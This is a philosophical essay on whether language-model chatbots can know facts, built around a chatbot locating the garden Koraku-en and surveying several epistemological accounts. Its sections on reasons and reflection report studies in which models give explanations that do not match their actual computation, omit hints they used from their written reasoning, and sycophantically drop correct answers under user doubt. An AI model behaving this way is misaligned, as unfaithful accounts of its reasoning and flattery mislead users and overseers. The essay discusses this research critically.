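The vault's owner would be content with a probe that reliably detects a missing diamond. People usually expect more of someone who they say knows something. They ask for reasons and complain if the answer is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could have this fuller standing. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about what these models can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

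L. A. Paul gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot where the garden Koraku-en is. The chatbot correctly answers that the garden is in Okayama, a city in western Japan.

### Instrumental knowledge

Paul argued in 2026 that the chatbot can have instrumental knowledge of this fact. Her account keeps the structure of justified true belief but adapts two of its conditions to a language model.

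1. The chatbot has an instrumental belief that Koraku-en is in Okayama.
2. The belief is true.
3. The belief is justified by the model's reliable and successful use of next-word generation.

To know where a garden is, the chatbot doesn't need to have seen one or be able to say why it answered as it did. As in reliabilism, it needs a good method rather than reasons.

Paul calls these conditions necessary, not sufficient, so a system that meets all three may still lack knowledge. The third condition rules out a thermostat because it generates no words. Taken literally, it also rules out AlphaZero, which generates moves. One could widen the condition to cover any reliable ability to produce the next item in a sequence, but a thermostat also produces a sequence, made up of "on" and "off". It may be better to distinguish the systems by how much they can do with their information. A thermostat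 can only switch the heat, whereas a chatbot that has the fact about Koraku-en might use it to correct a mistaken itinerary or to suggest where a traveller from Osaka should get off the train.

Here too, "reliable" has to be defined over a range of questions. Tokyo has a garden called Koishikawa Korakuen, and a model that answered "Okayama" whenever a question contained the name "Korakuen" would be wrong about that one. A fair test would include questions about both gardens, in several wordings, before anyone said that the chatbot knew where either was.

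### Worldly knowledge

People ordinarily have what Yildirim and Paul call worldly knowledge, which draws on a structured model of the world. Someone who knows her way around Okayama knows that the garden lies across a river from the castle. If the nearest bridge is closed, she can work out another route, because her model of the city includes the garden's location.

Paul holds that language models lack such world models. This is too strong as a general claim about networks trained on sequences, since Othello-GPT chose moves to fit a board that researchers had altered in its activations. The claim fits the Manhattan networks better, since the one trained on shortest routes could seldom recover from a single forced turn. For large chatbots the evidence is mixed and may vary by subject. On geography, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that simple probes could read the approximate latitude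 and longitude of many places from the activations of Llama 2, an open language model. A model like that carries some information about where Okayama lies relative to Osaka, but a probe can't show whether the model would use it to plan a journey.

Yildirim and Paul took a more permissive view in their 2023 article. They suggested that language models could recover worldly knowledge to some degree, depending on a trade-off between the resources a world model requires and the demands of the task. The later orbit experiments fit this suggestion fairly well, since the networks seem to have learned whatever structure helped them predict. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that is mostly asked which city a garden is in has little need to represent the city's street layout.

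### The map and the abacus

Other philosophers deny that language models have even instrumental knowledge. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, a 2024 letter replying to Yildirim and Paul, compare a language model to a map, which doesn't know the way home, and to an abacus, which isn't clever at arithmetic. People use these tools to navigate and calculate for their own purposes. On this view, only the people who make or use the tool have the knowledge.

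The comparison with a map is weaker than it first seems, because a map does not use the information printed on it. It therefore fails the second and third conditions for informational knowledge, as the card reading "Vienna" did. A language model's later layers do use what its earlier layers compute. Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Texas to "Austin" without anyone reading the intermediate step and acting on it. Being a tool doesn't rule out informational knowledge either, since a thermostat is a tool and meets the four conditions.

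Goddu and colleagues' second argument is about causes. They point out that psychologists normally use "instrumental knowledge" differently, for what a person or animal learns by noticing how outcomes depend on its own actions. A rat that presses a lever and gets food learns what pressing the lever does. Someone who repeatedly sees lights on a wall turn green, yellow, then red can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or what would change it. They conclude that no amount of prediction from observations can yield a grasp of making something happen.

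A barometer makes the difference between predicting and causing exact. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days, and that the needle is low on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Then

$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{needle low}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79.$$

If somebody pushes a barometer's needle down by hand, the chance of rain stays at 0.30. A learner that had only watched barometers could know exactly how likely rain is when the needle falls on its own and still have no grounds for the 0.30 figure.

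This is a sound point about passive observation, but a language model's training text also includes reports of people intervening, from physics experiments to complaints that pushing a barometer's needle brought no rain. A model can learn from these reports what interventions do, in roughly the way a person can learn about surgery without operating on anyone. Developers also train many current systems on more than prediction, rewarding them for reaching a result, and some of these systems run programs and receive the output. AlphaZero learned entirely from games in which its own moves affected the result, so it comes closer to the psychologists' sense of the term than a pure predictor does.

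This would probably not persuade Goddu and colleagues, because their deepest objection is that a language model isn't an agent. They write that it performs our tasks and has none of its own, and that it would be better to say it doesn't really do anything. They call it a "leap of faith" to treat a model as an agent, another to think that a model could turn into the thing it models, and a third to think that linking tokens by their probabilities could be a way to acquire causal knowledge. Yildirim and Paul had themselves used the phrase "leap of faith" about causal abstractions of the world.

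Yildirim and Paul can answer that they defined instrumental knowledge by a set of abilities, and that an ability doesn't have to serve the purposes of the thing that has it. That seems right for knowledge in the informational sense. But the objection still applies to full epistemic standing, since someone with nothing to find out and nothing to lose by being wrong would be an odd knower.

### Five definitions

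Part of the disagreement is over what "knowledge" means. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) restated five definitions from epistemology so that they could apply to a language model. They also asked about a hundred philosophers and computer scientists which definitions they preferred. The right-hand column below shows each definition applied to Koraku-en.

| What knowledge is | What the chatbot would need |
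|---|---|
| True belief | To answer "Okayama" with confidence, and to reject what conflicts with it |
| Justified true belief | Good support for the answer as well |
| A basic state that can't be broken down into belief and other parts (Timothy Williamson) | To be in that state, for which there is no agreed test |
| True belief reached through intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | To have reached the answer through something like care for the truth |
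| True belief that yields correct predictions (J. L. Austin) | To predict, for instance, that a train from Osaka to Hiroshima will stop near the garden |

A present-day chatbot could plausibly meet the first and last of these requirements for a well-known garden. It seems unable to meet the fourth unless training for accuracy counts as caring about accuracy. Two people could therefore agree on all of the model's behavior and internal workings and still disagree about whether it knows where Koraku-en is. It is more useful to ask which of the further requirements a given system meets.

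### Belief

Arguments that a chatbot has no beliefs often start from what a bare language model computes. Given "The garden Koraku-en is in", the model calculates which words are likely to follow in a large body of human text. On this view, "Okayama" correctly answers a question about text, and the user mistakes it for an answer about gardens.

But a true description of a system at one level doesn't rule out another at a higher level. Nerve cells pass ions across their membranes, and nobody takes this to show that people have no beliefs. Having information about Japan also helps a model predict text about Japan. And developers train chatbots further after the prediction stage, partly to give correct answers, so their training doesn't reward only likely continuations.

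Role play is a better reason for doubt. A chatbot told to play an ignorant tour guide may say that Koraku-en is in Tokyo. An actor who speaks that line still believes that the garden is in Okayama, but a model's helpful answers may also come from a character, the assistant that its developers trained it to produce. We could look for information that the model uses whichever character it plays, which it would lack if it gave each character its own geography. If the guide always gives a wrong location and the narrator of the same story corrects it, then the model must be using the true location even when the guide states a false one.

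Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for a belief-like state, which include coherence and use, would be a stricter test, and no chatbot has fully passed it. But belief in this sense comes in degrees, and models already have more of it than a parrot does, judging by the evidence that they use some of their facts, as Claude 3.5 Haiku used the one about Dallas.

### Reasons

The parrot comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who developed an idea of Wilfrid Sellars's. Sellars held in 1956 that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and so does more than describe it. Brandom imagined a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The bird may sort colours as reliably as any person, but it doesn't know that the thing is red, because it can't infer anything from its squawk, such as that the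 thing is coloured or that it isn't green.

Unlike the parrot, a chatbot can draw inferences from what it says. It can say that if Koraku-en is in Okayama, then it is in Japan and not in Tokyo, and it can make similar inferences about gardens it has just read about in the prompt. Current systems can move correctly from claim to claim over a wide range of subjects, which meets part of what Sellars and Brandom require. The two philosophers also require reasons, and chatbots give these so fluently that it is natural to assume the reasons explain the answers.

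A model's explanation of how it reached an answer often doesn't match the computation that produced it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) watched Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In another test, they asked for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423 and mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but its activations showed that it had worked backward from the 4 and chosen a value for the cosine that would give that answer. On an easier problem, whose steps it could compute, the written steps matched the computation.

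Models that reason at length before answering also give incomplete accounts of how they reach their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The reasoning therefore often left out something that affected the answer, though the steps it did include may have affected it too.

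The 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's report of the sport it had been thinking of depended on the state it described, but that the model also used information it wasn't ready to report to place its line breaks.

People sometimes do no better. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, explained their choice by its quality, and denied that its position mattered. Nobody concludes from this that people never have reasons. And someone who can think up a good argument for a claim on the spot seems able to justify it, even if she first came to believe it in some other way.

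Being able to justify an answer is different from holding it for a reason. A system can justify an answer if it can produce considerations that support it. It holds the answer for a reason if the answer depends on those considerations and would change without them. Chatbots can often justify their answers, but we have to test case by case whether they hold them for a reason. The garden case is easy to test. Suppose that the chatbot searches the web, opens a page about Koraku-en and cites it. We could give it the same page with "Okayama" changed to "Takamatsu" and see whether it follows the page, notices a conflict with the information it already had, or repeats "Okayama" and cites the altered page in support. The last result would show that its answer did not depend on the page it cited.

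Without a search, the chatbot has no record of which texts it learned the fact from, and it may invent a source if asked for one. Few people can say where they learned the capital of Austria either, but they can usually tell that they have forgotten the source.

### Reflection

Ernest Sosa would count much of this unreflective competence as knowledge of a lower kind. In 1985 he distinguished animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge is a direct response to the facts through perception or memory, with little or no reflection. Reflective knowledge also requires understanding how the belief came about and where it fits in a wider whole. Jun Otsuka, a philosopher of statistics, has applied the distinction to deep learning models. He finds it hard to deny that they already have some form of animal knowledge, but he doesn't think it is evident that they have reflective knowledge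 or will acquire it.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, takes a stricter view and counts only the reflective kind as knowledge. A person has it by understanding the grounds on which a claim counts as true or, failing that, by consistently checking how reliable the source is. Hila adds a duty to do this within one's own field. On this account, language models reliably pass on information whose grounds people worked out beforehand, but lack those grounds themselves.

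The standard seems to deny knowledge to a small child who sees that the cat is on the sofa. Hila's second route makes it easier for adults to meet, since they learn most things from others but can still ask whether a guidebook is any good. Hila's motive for the standard is also partly practical, the worry being that if people replace their own understanding with reliably correct answers, fewer of them will be able to tell when the answers fail. That may well be true even if animal knowledge is real knowledge, so it is a better argument for continuing to reflect for oneself than for denying that the chatbot has knowledge.

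Chatbots produce sentences that sound like reflection in Sosa's sense. Asked how it knows about Koraku-en, a chatbot will probably answer that it learned from text during training. That is true, but the model would say the same about any of its beliefs, including the false ones, so the answer contains general information about language models and nothing specific to this belief. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "known answer" features come closer to reflection because they affect whether the model answers at all, but they track how familiar a name is rather than how well grounded the answer is.

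Checking and retracting answers should be better evidence than talk about sources. A reflective knower who is asked "Are you sure?" reviews the grounds for the answer and changes it if they are bad. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that chatbots of that time often apologised and abandoned correct answers when a user expressed doubt. Newer models may hold their ground better, but the test is still a good one if it includes both right and wrong first answers. A chatbot that gives way only when it was wrong must be using some information about its own answer, whereas one that gives way in both cases is responding to the user's tone.

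### A rationale

Donald Gillies (2024), in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, prefers a different distinction from Sosa's. He grants that neural networks have knowing-how in Ryle's sense, since they do things that count as skills when people do them, such as translating or playing Go. He finds it very doubtful that they can provide what he calls knowledge with a rationale, where a theory or a causal account explains a result and connects it with other kinds of evidence.

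His first example comes from Leibniz. Every people known to the Greeks and Romans saw day and night alternate within twenty-four hours, but visitors to the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya discovered that the rule was false. More observations from inhabited places would not have helped. The theory of a rotating earth corrects the rule by specifying where it fails. It also allows evidence about tides and pendulums, which had seemed unrelated to sunrise, to support the corrected rule.

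Causal claims in medicine work the same way. In 1970 Ancel Keys reported a correlation of 0.84, across groups of men in seven countries, between the share of calories from saturated fat and deaths from coronary heart disease. The Japanese ate little saturated fat and had few of these deaths, but perhaps their genes protected them. Keys could test this by comparing them with Japanese emigrants who ate an American diet, and the emigrants had about the same rates as other Americans. Experiments on rabbits, autopsies and a randomised trial then added other kinds of support, which gave the correlation a rationale.

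According to Gillies, a network's result usually can't acquire a rationale, because the network is opaque. The image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012 had 60 million weights, and nobody can fit a function of that size into a body of theory. He allows a partial exception based on Sullivan's discussion of Deep Patient. People prepared and understood its training data, and what they know about the data can count for or against the model. He also argues that a rationale is indispensable in court. A judge must give grounds that an appeal court can examine, and it would be unjust to imprison someone on an unexplained verdict, however good the track record behind it.

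Bai, in *The Epistemology of Machine Learning*, rejects this demand, arguing that the justification of machine knowledge doesn't have to include transparency. Bai proposes formal, practical and model-based justifications instead. A chess engine's record can certainly justify a player who gets a winning move from it, but a record covers only the cases that went into it. The X-ray classifiers had excellent records on their own collections of images, but people had to find out what the networks responded to before they could tell where the classifiers would stop performing well.

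Opacity is also a matter of degree, and networks are less opaque than they were in 2012. Researchers can now identify some of the steps by which a network reaches an answer and check them by intervention, as they did with Leela's second move. This falls well short of explaining the whole network, but a rationale for one result may not require that.

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can write out a rationale. A chatbot can explain why the sun doesn't set in an Arctic summer, or write a mathematical proof, and a reader can check either without knowing anything about the model's weights. The system then gives the reader knowledge with a rationale, but it is less clear whether the model itself has both. In the orbit tests, large models that can state Newton's law mostly failed to apply it without a hint, like a student who has learned the law but doesn't yet understand what it is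 for.

The requirement hardly applies to Koraku-en. The only explanation for why the garden is in Okayama rather than another city is the history of the lord who had it built. People know where the garden is without knowing that history, so it would be strange to ask more of the chatbot.

### Answerability

People do expect to be able to come back and complain to anyone who tells them where a garden is. Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), explained the concept of knowledge by the need for good informants. Someone who wants to find out whether something is true looks for a person who is likely to be right about it and can be recognised as such. He contrasted an informant with a source of information, from which others can infer something. A tree's rings are a source of information about its age. A guest who comes in dripping wet is a source of information about the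 weather, and becomes an informant when she says that it is raining.

Both relations are possible with a chatbot. A researcher who reads coordinates from its activations with a probe, or measures how confident it is, treats it as a source of information. The user who asks about Koraku-en treats it as an informant. In some ways it behaves like one, for instance by adding unasked that Tokyo has a garden with a similar name. It can also take a follow-up question, which counts against the view that it is really an elaborate clock that indicates but doesn't tell. Some animal signals don't fit either category neatly. A monkey's alarm call, for example, does more than wet clothes do but less than testimony.

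Brandom's account of assertion is more demanding. To assert something is to take on a commitment, so that others may rely on the claim, ask for its grounds and hold the speaker responsible if it fails. In an abstract in *Posters I Abstracts*, from the PT-AI conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, Daniel Bracker, René van Woudenberg and Christopher Ranalli argue that ChatGPT cannot assert or promise, that it lacks fitting mental states such as belief and intention, and that it can give testimony only with many qualifications.

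The best evidence against full standing is what happens after a mistake. Suppose the chatbot places Koraku-en in Tokyo, a user objects, and it apologises. It will probably say "Okayama" for the rest of that conversation. But the exchange changes only the activations, not the weights, so the next user may get "Tokyo" again. A person who retracted a claim to one listener and repeated it to the next would soon lose her standing as an informant. A system that keeps notes between conversations can do better, and developers can retrain a model on its errors, though then the developers are the ones responding to the complaint.

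Courts have so far also looked to the people behind the system. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who had relied on a wrong answer about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. The decision was about liability, not epistemology, but it fits the way people assign blame, since the chatbot had no money to pay damages and no reputation that it could be said to care about.

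One could reply that answerability is a social arrangement, and that people might extend it to machines by giving them lasting memory, a public record and penalties that change how they behave. Companies are answerable for what they say, although they have no feelings. Extending answerability to machines seems possible in principle, and full standing would then depend on institutions as well as on the machine. An unchanged model could gain it, much as KataGo could lose knowledge when its opponents learned a trick. Today's chatbots have at most fragments of such an arrangement, and answerability is probably the requirement that current systems are furthest from meeting.

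### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and several colleagues regard large models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which let people draw on what others have found out. They would say that all these requirements are misdirected. A library doesn't have to believe its books or answer for them for a visitor to learn from their authors where Koraku-en is. On this view, a chatbot that says "Okayama" passes on the knowledge of many writers rather than its own.

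Unlike libraries, chatbots also produce sentences that nobody has written before. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who call the library view "bibliotechnism", show that this alone doesn't refute the view. A new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human texts whose words and patterns it recombines, somewhat as a photocopied collage does from its sources. New names are a harder case for them. Suppose a gardener sends a chatbot the measurements of a pond she has just dug, and the chatbot starts calling it Heron Pond and uses that name when giving advice about it. No earlier text used "Heron Pond" for this pond, so the name can't have inherited its reference from one. The reference would be easy to explain if the chatbot had beliefs about the pond and intended to refer to it.

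Lederman and Mahowald don't claim outright that the chatbot has beliefs, desires and intentions, but they point to interpretationism, the view that a system has these attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Interpretationists can accept that language models have such attitudes, which would solve the puzzle of how the name refers. A defender of the library view might say instead that the gardener fixes the reference when she reads the name and accepts it. That is plausible for her pond, but harder to defend when two programs exchange messages about a file that one of them has named, and no person reads the messages.

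The solution commits its supporters to less than it may seem to. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs, and that they make no claim about consciousness, sentience or intelligence. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to his thermostat on similar grounds. A system could have beliefs about a pond and the intention to name it, and in this respect be more like a librarian than a library, but still be unable to give reasons for them or answer for a mistake.

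The library comparison is weakest on the point the four conditions test. A library with a book on Okayama holds the garden's location in a form any reader can use, but no part of the library uses that location to work out which train to catch. A chatbot sometimes does this when it advises a traveller, and if it gets the train wrong, the mistake needn't be in any of the texts it learned from.
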